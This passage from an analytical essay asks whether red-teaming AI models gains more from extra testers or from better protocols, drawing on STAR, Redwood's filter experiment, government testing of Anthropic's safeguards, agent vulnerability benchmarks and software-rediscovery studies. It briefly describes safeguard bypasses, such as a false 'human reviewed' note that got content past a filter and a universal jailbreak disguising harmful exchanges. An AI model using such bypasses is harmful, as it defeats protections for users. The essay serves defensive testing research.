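Still, as Feffer and colleagues point out, rewriting a brief takes almost no effort, so even a small benefit would justify it. They also argue that a success rate is impossible to interpret without knowing what instructions the red-teamers were given. If they found few failures in some area, the brief may be the reason.

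### Assigning topics and choosing judges

Instructions can also differ between testers. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a project at Google in which 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary language model.

Their software wrote a separate assignment for each conversation, specifying a safety rule to break, how aggressively to attack, and a use to imitate, such as entertainment or a search for information. Testers also had to commit to a topic they chose themselves. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the assignment named a group to target by race, gender or both. One tester might have to make a mild attempt to elicit a stereotype about Asian women, while the next made an aggressive attempt to elicit bad medical advice.

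Random assignment allowed Weidinger and colleagues to look for patterns that no single conversation could reveal. When they considered race and gender separately, the model was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about one group than another. But it was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. If testers had picked their own targets, some combinations of race and gender might have had too few conversations for anyone to notice the difference. Adding testers might eventually fill those gaps, but assigning the groups does so directly.

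Weidinger and colleagues also changed who judged the results. Two people rated each conversation and explained their reasons, and a third resolved any strong disagreement. Medical professionals judged medical answers. For hate speech and stereotypes, the team compared judges from the targeted group with judges from outside it.

Judges from the targeted group found a broken rule in 45% of these conversations. The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its table gives 39%. Neither seems right, because the same table puts the outsiders' rate at 41% for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes, so the combined rate should also be about 41%. Among individual rules, only hate speech showed a statistically significant difference, with insiders finding a violation in 50% of conversations and outsiders in 41%. Outsiders therefore recorded nearly a fifth fewer failures from the same kind of testing.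 If the insiders were right, hiring more testers would not have recovered the violations that the outside judges missed.

Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks and did not do significantly better than outsiders. For this kind of harm, a developer that recruits people for their personal experience may gain more by asking them to judge conversations than to attack the model.

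### Tools that speed up the search

A good tool can have the same effect as a larger team. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured this in an experiment now mainly of historical interest. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a filter to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors then tried to describe an injury in a way the filter would accept.

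The tool highlighted the words that most affected the filter's decision. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool offered plausible replacements, starting with those that made the filter rate the passage safest. Contractors could still write whatever they liked.

Contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find each failure in the original filter without the tool, and 13 minutes with it. Redwood then trained the filter on earlier successful attacks, which made it harder to fool. Against this stronger version, the average was 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. At these rates, ten contractors with the tool would have found about as many failures as 15 without it against the original filter, or 17 against the stronger one. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without the tool.

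These figures count successful passages, many of which may have exploited the same weakness. A tool that suggests words could encourage this by leading testers to the same tricks. The highlighting also relied on the filter's internal calculations, which an outside tester with only a chat window could not see.

Newer tools often use language models to suggest prompts. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes one that varies prompts by adopting personas. The tool's designers recruited 11 professional red-teamers, who first spent about ten minutes rewriting three prompts by hand and later compared that with the automated methods. Simpler help may be enough for beginners. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) cites research by Dominique and colleagues in which prompt templates improved the performance of non-expert outside testers. This is some evidence that protocol changes help human testers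 as well as simulated attackers.

### Access to more of the system

Researchers usually divide access to a model into three levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as sending queries and reading the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access exposes the internals fully. With black-box access, testers can sample only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so what they find depends heavily on their technique. Methods that use the internals can reveal behaviour that sampling missed.

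Anthropic has given government testers much more access than a chat window provides. The company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute received early versions of its safeguards, models with and without protection, and internal documents that included known vulnerabilities. They could also see the scores that its filters gave each attempt, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close, much as Redwood's contractors could.

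The government testers found that content could get past an early filter if it included a false note saying a human had reviewed it. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response instead of patching that one attack. Anthropic says deeper access made more sophisticated discoveries possible. The AI Security Institute also says its tests benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

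Neither organisation reports how many flaws the same testers would have found with ordinary access. The testers were unusually skilled, and Anthropic was in daily contact with them during critical phases. The announcement doesn't provide enough evidence to separate the effect of access, which may have been large, from the effects of expertise and time. Anthropic sees a place for both approaches because public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find complex attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

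Better data come from tests on ordinary software. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents, each running a different model, 132 real flaws to find. Each flaw let someone do something the application's own rules forbade. In one application, for example, an ordinary user could create an access token for an administrator's account. Yang and colleagues disguised the applications to make it harder for the agents to rely on published reports of the flaws. Each agent tried to find each flaw once using only the running application and once with the source code as well.

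Their results make it possible to compare better access with a larger team, if the best agent stands for a single tester.

| Flaws found, out of 132 | Without source code | With source code |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent | 26 | 35 |
| All six agents together | 41 | 58 |

The best agent found nine more flaws when given the source code. Adding the other five agents without the code raised the total by 15, but it took six times as many attempts, whereas sharing the code takes a developer very little effort. Doing both raised the total by 32, more than the two separate gains combined, so access to the code seems to have made the extra agents more valuable, at least in this test.

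The six agents found 22 flaws only with the source code, but they also found five only without it. Each agent had a single attempt under each condition, so chance may explain some of these differences. The results are also only indirect evidence about people attacking a model, because the testers were AI agents and the flaws were in software.

More time and money helped much less. Yang and colleagues picked ten flaws that none of the six agents had found, raised the limits from 20 minutes and $5 to an hour and $50, and added two newer models. Only eight of 160 attempts succeeded, and five of those finished within the original limits. Model providers' safeguards blocked another 21 attempts, including all 20 by one of the new models. One agent spent the whole hour and $27.62 on theories about passwords and logins and never found the flaw.

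The agents most often failed because they didn't work out which rule the application was supposed to enforce. In Gitea, a website for sharing code, people with permission only to read a project should not be able to download an unpublished release. One agent reported four genuine defects in Gitea but never realised that the release was unpublished. A human red-teamer who doesn't know what a model is supposed to refuse could easily make a similar mistake. This is a reason to give testers detailed policies, even though definitions of harm were associated with lower success rates in Feffer and colleagues' simulations.

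### Whether detailed instructions narrow the search

A detailed protocol could make testers work too much alike. If fifty people follow the same steps, they may find little more than one person would, and the organiser loses the variety that was the main reason for hiring so many. Feffer and colleagues' results on specificity give this objection some support.

| Kind of harm | Vague instructions | Medium | Specific |
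|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More specific instructions led to fewer successes for two of the three kinds of harm. Against GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded of the open models, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with vague instructions to about 5% with medium or specific ones. Feffer and colleagues think that models refuse prompts that name a severe harm, such as making ricin, but answer broader ones. For loss of autonomy, they think that narrow instructions limit the attacker's search.

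But the tasks also changed as the instructions became more specific. Under "loss of autonomy", the medium-level instructions were about copyright infringement, and the most specific ones gave the example of reproducing a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. A small model might fail at that because it hasn't memorized the novel, which wouldn't be evidence about whether detailed instructions narrow a search. The objection is also about whether the attacks became more alike, which success rates don't measure.

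*STAR* has more direct evidence. Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with attacks from an Anthropic exercise and a DEF CON event, which both gave testers more freedom. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used software to sort them into 20 groups by subject. They concluded that open-ended instructions had not produced broader coverage.

Published counts from the three exercises suggest a slightly less favourable result for structured assignments. The three largest subject groups contained 56% of the *STAR* conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. *STAR* was a little more concentrated than the others, but on subjects its organisers had chosen: gender and racial bias, racism, and medicine. The largest DEF CON groups covered how the model was trained, personal and financial data, and passwords. The exercises used different models and testers,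 so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. The counts do show that people concentrate on a few subjects even when an organiser leaves them fairly free.

The objection is strongest when every tester gets the same detailed brief. *STAR* varied its detailed assignments from one conversation to the next, so two testers who followed their instructions exactly could still do very different things. An organiser who wants variety can write it into the assignments.

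Specialists may need more freedom. Weidinger and colleagues concede that experts could find it harder to use their knowledge under fixed assignments, and suggest treating the assignments as starting points. OpenAI already lets outside testers refine or expand the priorities its staff set. Extra information can help, but it can also mislead. When Yang and colleagues restored the names of 20 applications, the success rate nearly doubled, from 21% to 41%, but one agent that recognised Gitea pursued unrelated flaws from Gitea's past.

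Ren and colleagues warn that red-teaming can become a formality in which people focus on complying with a process instead of finding risks. A long protocol gives them more to comply with. An organiser can guard against this by assigning topics for most of an exercise and letting testers choose their own for the rest. If testers keep finding serious flaws outside the assigned topics, the organiser should change the assignments.

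## How to calculate which change finds more flaws

To compare hiring with a better protocol, let $n$ be the number of testers and $p$ the detection probability of one particular flaw. A single tester misses that flaw with probability $1-p$. If the testers work independently, they all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a flaw with $p=0.1$, the chance that at least one tester finds it is 10% with one tester, 19% with two and 65% with ten. The second tester adds nine percentage points instead of ten because both testers find the flaw 1% of the time.

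A model has many flaws, and some are much easier to find than others. Adding up the chances for all of them gives the expected number of distinct flaws found:

$$\sum_j \left[1-(1-p_j)^n\right],$$

where $p_j$ is the detection probability of flaw $j$.

Starting with one tester, doubling $n$ has almost the same effect as doubling $p$ when $p$ is small. Two testers both miss a flaw with probability $(1-p)^2 = 1-2p+p^2$, and one tester with twice the detection probability misses it with probability $1-2p$. The difference is $p^2$. If $p=0.02$, the two testers have a 3.96% chance of finding the flaw, and the one better tester has a 4% chance.

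For rare flaws, the formula gives an organiser almost no reason to prefer one change to the other. The choice depends on three other factors. Some flaws have $p=0$ under the current protocol, such as the voice imitation that OpenAI's text-only testers could not hear. Testers may also find the same flaws more often than independent searchers would, and one change may cost more than the other.

### A worked example

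As an invented example, suppose a model has 100 flaws. Fifty are easy to find ($p=0.2$), thirty are hard ($p=0.02$), and twenty can't be found with the current protocol ($p=0$). A new protocol would raise $p$ to 0.04 for the hard flaws and to 0.05 for the twenty that can't currently be found, but wouldn't change it for the easy ones.

| Testers and protocol | Easy flaws found | Hard | Unreachable | Total |
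|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, current | 44.6 | 5.5 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 20, current | 49.4 | 10.0 | 0 | 59.4 |
| 10, new | 44.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 62.7 |
| 2, current | 18.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 19.2 |
| 4, current | 29.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 31.8 |
| 2, new | 18.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 22.3 |

(Rounding makes the last row appear not to add up.)

Doubling the team finds almost ten more flaws than the new protocol when there are two testers, but about three fewer when there are ten. With eight testers, each option finds about 57 flaws. The result reverses because of the easy flaws. Two testers miss 32 of them, and two more people will find many of those. Ten testers miss only about five, so ten more people can find few additional ones. The hard flaws barely affect the comparison, since doubling $n$ and doubling $p$ have almost the same effect on how many are found.

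That comparison assumes that the new protocol costs as much as doubling the team. If its price is fixed, the crossover moves.

| Price of the new protocol | Smallest existing team for which it beats hiring |
|---|---|
| 1 tester | 4 |
| 5 testers | 8 |
| 10 testers | 9 |
| 20 testers | 11 |

The protocol's price rises twentyfold in this table, but the threshold rises only from four testers to eleven, because even twenty more people add little once a team has found most of the easy flaws. For an organiser with ten testers, the new protocol is worth as much as 17 more testers. An organiser with two should hire a third, which brings the total to 26 flaws, before paying even one tester's fee for the protocol.

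Triage makes hiring less attractive, because reading duplicate reports could cost more than hiring the testers who submit them. If testers report everything they find, ten of them under the current protocol submit about 106 reports covering 50 flaws. Another ten would add 106 more reports but only nine new flaws. Switching to the new protocol instead would add 16 reports and 13 new flaws.

Severity can also change which option is better. If each hard or unreachable flaw counts ten times as much as an easy one, doubling a team of two testers adds 23 points and the new protocol adds 31, so the protocol is better even for a team this small.

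However, the example's assumptions favour the new protocol. Testers have limited time, and a brief that asks them to look for obscure failures may distract them from obvious ones. If the detection probability of the easy flaws fell from 0.2 to 0.15, ten testers under the new protocol would find 58 flaws, slightly fewer than twenty testers would find under the current one. The same would happen if the new protocol raised the detection probability of the unreachable flaws only to 0.02. An organiser can't look up these probabilities, and the results of past testing don't include flaws with $p=0$. The organiser can estimate the probabilities by planting flaws, if these resemble the real ones.

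An organiser can make both changes. Twenty testers under the new protocol would find 79 flaws, 29 more than the original ten testers would find under the old one. The separate gains from hiring and from the protocol add up to only 22. The combined gain is larger because the new protocol lets testers find flaws they couldn't find before, which gives the extra testers more to find. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave six AI agents an application's source code.

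### When testers share a blind spot

Everything so far assumes that testers succeed or fail independently. If twenty independent testers each have a chance $p=0.1$ of finding a flaw, at least one of them finds it 88% of the time. If they all run the same tool, which finds the flaw either for everyone or for no one, each tester still has a 10% chance, but the whole team's chance is also only 10%. On average, two testers find the flaw in either case, but with the shared tool either all twenty find it or none do.

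Most real teams will fall between these two cases. If the twenty testers used four unrelated tools, five people to each, the chance of finding this flaw would be $1-0.9^4$, or 34%, the same as with four independent testers, though the developer would be paying all twenty.

Dependence between testers can greatly reduce the benefit of a new protocol, just as it can with hiring. In the worked example, ten testers using the new protocol found eight of the twenty unreachable flaws. If the protocol instead relied on one shared tool that worked for all the testers or for none, they would find only one of those flaws on average. The total number of flaws found would fall to about 56, and hiring would be the better choice.

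Organisers can also make testers overlap *less* than independent searchers would. If ten testers each took a different tenth of the possible failures and found every flaw in it, each would find 10% of the flaws on average, and together they would find all of them. Ten independent testers with the same 10% success rate would find 65%. No real tester is that thorough, but assigning topics can still help by reducing overlap, even if it makes nobody better at finding flaws.

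### What usability researchers measured

Usability researchers have used the same formula for decades. They look for places where a product confuses people, either by watching users attempt set tasks or by heuristic evaluation, in which evaluators judge the design against established principles. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, collected five studies of users and six heuristic evaluations. They fitted the curve

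$$\text{Found}(i)=N\left(1-(1-\lambda)^i\right),$$

where $i$ is the number of users or evaluators, $N$ is the number of problems in the interface and $\lambda$ is the detection probability of an average problem. The curve matched the data closely, with a mean $\lambda$ of 0.31. At that value, five people find 84% of the problems and ten find 98%.

However, the fitted $\lambda$ varied widely around the average. It was 0.12 for an office suite, so five users would find 47% of the problems. It was 0.58 for the best group of evaluators on a telephone banking system, so five of them would find 99%.

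Using one $\lambda$ for all problems also makes the curve overestimate how many of them testers find. Nielsen and Landauer argued that they could add up the separate processes by which people find each problem and treat the sum as one process. That works for the total number of sightings but not for the number of *distinct* problems. In the worked example, the average detection probability across all 100 flaws is 0.106. With that average, the formula predicts that ten testers will find 67 flaws, but the correct figure is 50.

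They also offered a quick way to estimate $\lambda$ from a few evaluations by dividing the average number of problems that a pair of evaluators finds by the average that one evaluator finds, and subtracting the result from 2. If individuals average ten problems and pairs average 17, $\lambda$ is 0.3. Estimates from two or three people vary a lot, but they become reasonably steady with about six. The method leaves out flaws that nobody can reach, so in the worked example it would give 0.19 instead of 0.106.

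Three groups evaluated the banking system: 31 people without usability training, 19 usability specialists and 14 "double specialists" who also knew that kind of interface. On average, one untrained evaluator found 22% of the problems, one usability specialist found 41% and one double specialist found 60%. The fitted curve for the untrained group levelled off at 12 problems, while the curves for both groups of specialists levelled off at 16. Taken literally, that means no number of untrained evaluators would have found the last four, though the model tends to underestimate totals.

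Nielsen and Landauer also cite earlier work by Nielsen on tests in which users think aloud. In those tests, the number of problems found had a correlation of 0.76 with the methodological quality of the test. This doesn't prove that better methods caused the extra finds, since careful experimenters may also be more observant. But it suggests that how people ran the test mattered a great deal, even when they nominally used the same technique.

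They then added costs, assuming that for a medium-to-large project a heuristic evaluation cost $4,000 to set up and $600 per evaluator, and that each problem found was worth $15,000. The sixteenth evaluator would find about a twentieth of a problem, worth around $730, and the seventeenth would not cover the $600 fee. It was therefore worth hiring up to 16 evaluators, but the return per dollar was highest with about four. When they added $20,000 for producing each new version of the interface, the return per dollar was highest with about eight. High fixed costs favour larger teams, so a developer that has already spent heavily on a secure testing environment should put more people in it.

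An unlucky team may also find far fewer flaws than average. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) drew random groups from a test with 60 users. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%. A developer that needs to be confident of finding most of the reachable flaws may therefore want more testers than the average result alone would justify.

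The shape of the discovery curve should carry over to AI models, because it follows from people searching separately, but the popular advice that five users are enough should not. That advice depends on a $\lambda$ of around 0.3, from studies where most of the problems got in the way of ordinary use. Red-teamers often look for failures that ordinary use almost never triggers. If a typical flaw had $p=0.02$, five testers would find about 10% of such flaws.

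### Users or tasks

Lindgaard and Chattratichart (2007) came closest to comparing the two kinds of spending within usability testing. They analysed nine commercial teams that had run usability tests for CUE-4, a study in which professional teams evaluated the same product. Each team chose how many users to test and how many tasks to give them. The share of problems a team found and the share of new problems both correlated significantly with the number of tasks, but not with the number of users.

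This is what the formula would predict if most of the missed problems had $p=0$. A user who is never asked to cancel a booking won't discover that the cancel button is broken, and neither will the next fifty users with the same tasks. Human Factors International (2007), a usability consultancy, summarised the argument by saying that "how many users" is the wrong question.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. With nine teams, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate benefit from extra users could easily have gone undetected. Teams weren't randomly assigned a number of tasks, and those that wrote more may have been more diligent in other ways. Teams also seem to have trimmed their reports. According to Creative Bloq's *Usability testing myths*, few teams in the CUE studies listed more than 50 problems, because they knew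 that a longer report would be useless to the client. If a team leaves out minor findings, testing more users may reveal more problems without adding any to its report.

For AI models, the closest equivalent of a task is a kind of use or harm listed in the red-teamers' brief. Adding kinds of harm would probably help for the same reason that adding tasks did. But red-teamers usually have more freedom than usability subjects, who do what the experimenter asks. Because red-teamers may try something the brief omits, recruiting more of them is probably more useful than recruiting more usability subjects appeared to be in CUE-4.

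### Reading technique in software inspection

Experiments on software inspection have tested both adding people and changing the protocol. In an inspection, several people read a document or piece of code separately, note possible faults, and usually meet to agree on a list. Adam Porter and Lawrence Votta worked on a series of these experiments in the 1990s, some with students and some with professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company.

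One set compared reading techniques. "Ad hoc" reviewers received a general description of the types of fault and looked for all of them however they liked. "Checklist" reviewers received a list of detailed questions. "Scenario" reviewers each received a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault (inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions). The three members of a scenario team had different procedures, so using scenarios changed both the technique and how the team divided the work.

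The first experiment used 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta repeated it with 18 professionals in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. Teams of three inspected specifications for a water-level monitor, with 42 known faults, and a car's cruise control, with 26. Each reviewer had two hours per document. Teams of professionals using the Scenario method found 38% of the faults, compared with 21% for teams using the other methods. Student teams found 51% with the Scenario method and 35% with the others.

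The formula gives a rough estimate of how many extra people the scenarios were worth. If one ordinary team of professionals finds 21% of the faults, two independent teams should find $1-0.79^2$, or 38%, which is what one scenario team achieved. Two ordinary teams of students should find 58%, a little more than one scenario team's 51%. The scenarios were therefore worth roughly one additional team of three to the professionals, and somewhat less to the students. This calculation overstates what the additional team would find, because it treats every fault as equally easy to find. An organisation would also have to pay the extra reviewers at every inspection, but might be able to write a scenario once and reuse it.

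Professionals who used checklists, which were the industry's standard method, found fewer faults than those who used no technique. They found 17% of the faults in one document, compared with 24%, and 15% in the other, compared with 27%.

Porter and Votta report in *What Makes Inspections Work?* that scenario reviewers were better at finding the faults their procedures targeted and no worse at finding others. The second result mattered because the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did, and a common worry about narrow assignments is that people will ignore everything else.

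The result for professionals rests on only four scenario inspections by three teams. More seriously, an independent replication failed. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) used the original researchers' materials and found no evidence that scenarios did better. It described difficulties in applying those materials where the culture and skills were different. The scenarios may have suited only some reviewers, or the original effect may have been smaller than it looked. Either way, a developer shouldn't assume that a protocol that worked for one group of testers will work for another.

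The scenarios are the closest of these methods to a red-teaming brief that gives each person a different kind of harm and a procedure for eliciting it. The experiments support trying such a brief, but they don't show how many more flaws it would find. The reviewers were reading fixed documents for faults that the researchers had already catalogued, and nobody has a full list of a model's flaws.

### Team size in software inspection

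Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, directly tested the effect of team size. Over 18 months, they randomly assigned each of 88 inspections at Lucent to a team of one, two or four reviewers, drawn mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces of code went to two teams, and in some of those cases the code's author had to fix the flaws the first team found before the second team began.

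Teams of two found more faults than single reviewers, but teams of four did no better than teams of two, and effort rose with every added reviewer. Porter and colleagues concluded that organisations could cut their usual four reviewers to two without losing effectiveness.

The individual reviewers' results weaken this apparent evidence against hiring. Reviewers worked alone before each team met. Those on teams of four found about as many faults each as those on teams of two, and in the typical inspection no two reviewers found the same fault. Teams of four should therefore have found nearly twice as many faults in total, but the extra faults somehow did not appear in the final count.

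Larger teams discarded more of the issues their members brought to meetings, and Porter and colleagues suspected that some of those were real faults, though they didn't know how many. Only 13% of the issues from individual reading turned out to be true faults, so a busy meeting could plausibly have discarded real faults along with the many false reports.

Chance is another possible explanation. The comparison involved 26 two-person and 13 four-person inspections, all in single sessions. The code under inspection was typically about 300 lines long, and a typical inspection found 12 faults per thousand lines, so most teams found three or four. With counts that low, differences in how many faults the code contained could easily hide the effect of team size. Porter and colleagues had run simulations suggesting that as few as five inspections of each type could reveal a modest difference, but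 the result depended heavily on how much the code varied.

*Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) re-examined inspection data to find what else affected performance. The size and function of the code, together with which reviewers inspected it, explained half of the variation in effectiveness, while team size and the other structural features explained 3%. *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections* (Carver, 2003) also notes that inspectors differ widely even when they use the same technique. An organiser deciding between two reviewers and four may therefore gain more from selecting two carefully than from adding two more.

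Porter and Votta concluded from their experiments that better techniques for individual reviewers mattered more than the structure of the inspection. This doesn't quite show that protocols matter more than people, because "structure" included not only team size but also sessions and repairs, which a red-teaming organiser would set in the protocol. One such protocol change, making programmers fix the code between two sessions, had no clear benefit, and for two-person teams it doubled the typical wait before the meetings were over, from ten working days to twenty. The results also don't directly show how many extra reviewers a better technique is worth, because the experiments on technique used requirements documents and those on team size used code.

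Comparing two reviewers with four does not settle whether an AI developer should go from ten testers to twenty. Red-teamers often work for days and send reports to a panel, whereas these reviewers read for an hour or two and then met. Still, the missing faults suggest that a developer that doubles its testers should count what they find both before and after triage, because a low total might mean that the new testers found nothing or that the panel discarded what they found.

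There is a little evidence on how to avoid such losses. Porter and Votta describe an experiment with 21 graduate students and 27 professionals in which the members of each group first read a document separately. Some groups then met, while members of the others read it alone a second time. The groups that never met found more faults, but someone still had to weed out their false alarms afterwards.

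## How often independent testers find the same flaw

An extra tester adds less the more their findings overlap with everyone else's. If each tester has a 50% chance of finding each flaw, the first two will have found about three quarters of what a third reports. If the chance is 5%, they will have found about a tenth of it.

Low overlap can occur whether testers find many flaws or hardly any, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many each tester found. Suppose each tester has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw. If the model has 1,000 flaws, each tester finds about 50 and the third adds about 45 new ones, so hiring more testers is worthwhile. If the model has only 20 flaws, the overlap rate is the same, but each tester finds about one and the third adds 0.9 of a new flaw on average. The organiser might then do better to find out why testers rarely succeed.

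Nearly all the measurements come from software security, where researchers studied rediscovery to judge how urgently vendors should fix known vulnerabilities and how risky it is for governments to keep them secret for spying. Both the urgency and the risk are greater when someone else is likely to find the same vulnerability soon.

### Estimates from software

Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued that software contains so many vulnerabilities that two people will rarely find the same one. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, tested this against Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. In those bulletins, Microsoft credited a finder for 182 vulnerabilities. For 14 of them, or 7.7%, it credited two or three people who had worked independently. Ozment confirmed their independence from the finders' public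 reports or by email.

Ozment's count covers only rediscoveries reported before Microsoft released a patch, because hardly anyone reports a vulnerability after that. Patches usually took less than three months, but eight of the 14 rediscovered vulnerabilities took at least 91 days to patch, and three took more than a year, as one would expect if a longer wait gives other people more time to find the same flaw. Ozment thought the true rate was probably higher than 7.7%, since Microsoft may not have credited everyone.

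Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, published a lower estimate in 2017. They had access to a private collection of 207 zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the vendor doesn't yet know about. Somebody else publicly disclosed about 5.8% of them within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days. Herr, Schneier and Morris report these figures in *Taking Stock* (2017) but dispute them, pointing out that only about 127 of the vulnerabilities had accurate dates and that nobody outside RAND could check the data. RAND wanted a collection like the one a sophisticated state might hold. Vulnerabilities chosen for secret use are presumably harder to find than most, so a low rate isn't surprising.

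Herr and colleagues used public and vendor records instead. They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity. Overall, 12.7% had reports from at least two parties.

| Product | Vulnerabilities | Reported by two or more parties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
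| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

(The study's abstract dates the Android data to 2016 and 2017, but its description of the method gives July 2015 to November 2016.)

The figure for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, is close to meaningless because OpenSSL's records omit the most famous rediscovery of the period. A Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the Heartbleed vulnerability within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL credited only the Google researcher.

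For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report to the vendor. Chrome's rediscovery rate was 6.9% after one month, 9.5% after three and 10.2% after a year. Android's was 13.9%, 20.2% and 21.9% at the same points. The Android data gave only the month of each report, though, and just 20 of the 77 second reports arrived in the same month as the first.

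About 20% of the rediscovered vulnerabilities in Chrome had at least three finders, as did about 30% of those in Firefox and Android, and one vulnerability had 11 duplicate reports. If every Chrome vulnerability had been equally easy to find and had stayed open equally long, only about 6% of the rediscovered ones would have had three or more finders, given a rediscovery rate of 10.8%. The excess suggests that a minority of flaws were much easier to find than the rest, or that something led several people to look in the same place.

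### Why the first version gave higher rates

*Taking Stock* first appeared in July 2017 with rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. Herr and colleagues had relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's bug tracker, which turned out to cover more than independent rediscoveries. ClusterFuzz, a Google system that feeds Chrome junk input until it crashes, had automatically filed many of the duplicates. In other cases, one person had reported the same vulnerability twice.

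For the October revision, the researchers checked Chrome's duplicates by hand and kept only those from different parties. One Chrome text-handling vulnerability had two supposed duplicates from other people, but one concerned different software and nobody could reproduce the other. The researchers also added records that had since become public and applied stricter rules to Firefox, whose duplicate rate fell from 17.1% to 14.0%.

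The revised count still includes vulnerabilities that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider found. It also includes those that two people found with the same tool, because neither had learned of the flaw from the other. This definition of independence suits a government worried about criminals, who can download the tool too. It is less suited to an organiser deciding whether to hire a second tester, because it does not separate out finders who may have run the same program on the same code. Herr and colleagues also could not rule out subtler influences. For example, when two well-known researchers published several vulnerabilities in Microsoft's malware scanner, other people could infer that it was a good place to look.

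### A larger study of two browsers

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) analysed far more data in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*: 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, from 2008 to 2022, and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. They separated stable releases, which the public uses, from development releases, which mostly testers use.

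| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found again | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Chromium's stable releases had about six and a half times as many outside reporters as its development releases, and patches took about six and a half times as long. Both differences should produce more rediscovery, but the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues conclude that the vulnerabilities left in stable releases are harder to find, because testers catch many of the easy ones during development. A large group of testers can therefore find few of the same flaws if someone has already removed the easy ones.

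The chance of rediscovery also fell steeply with time. Among Chromium vulnerabilities that were still unpatched, the chance that somebody would find one again on day $t$ after the first report was roughly

$$0.01\,t^{-0.70}.$$

By day 30, the daily chance of rediscovery was less than a tenth of what it had been on the first day. Firefox followed a similar curve, with an exponent of −0.61. If every vulnerability were equally hard to find and people searched at a steady pace, the daily chance would stay constant. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited number of vulnerabilities are easy, so several people find them within days, while the rest may stay hidden for a long time. They also considered whether people find vulnerabilities soon after a programmer introduces them, which would lead several people to search the same code at once, but they didn't test this.

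Duplicates made up 15% of the valid reports for Chromium and 21% for Firefox. These figures are well above the share of vulnerabilities that were found more than once, because many people can report the same popular vulnerability. An organiser needs the share of duplicate reports to estimate triage work, but the share of rediscovered vulnerabilities to estimate how much two testers' findings overlap.

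In the same data, insiders and outsiders tended to find different types of flaws. Google's own reports on Chromium were most often about errors at the boundaries of memory buffers, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory that the program had already released. The two groups' findings also differed significantly in severity and in the parts of the browser affected, and the same was true of Firefox. This supports hiring people who work differently from the existing team, though a difference in types doesn't directly measure how many individual flaws both groups found.

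### Why the rates can't be ranked

The studies counted different flaws over different periods, so their figures don't establish that overlap in software is between 4% and 22%.

| Study | Flaws in the count | Time allowed for a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft vulnerabilities with a credited finder | Until the patch | 7.7% |
| RAND | Zero-days in a private collection | One year | 5.8% |
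| Herr and colleagues | Mostly severe vulnerabilities in four products | Until the patch | 12.7% |
| Atefi and colleagues | All severities in two browsers | Until the patch | 4.3–12.4% |

A rate of 10% in a week would indicate far more overlap than 10% in a year. Herr and colleagues describe their rates as annual, but most of the vulnerabilities had a patch long before a year had passed, so the records can't show who would have found them later. Compounding one month's rate over twelve would be just as wrong, because rediscovery slowed down quickly. Chrome's 6.9% would become 58%.

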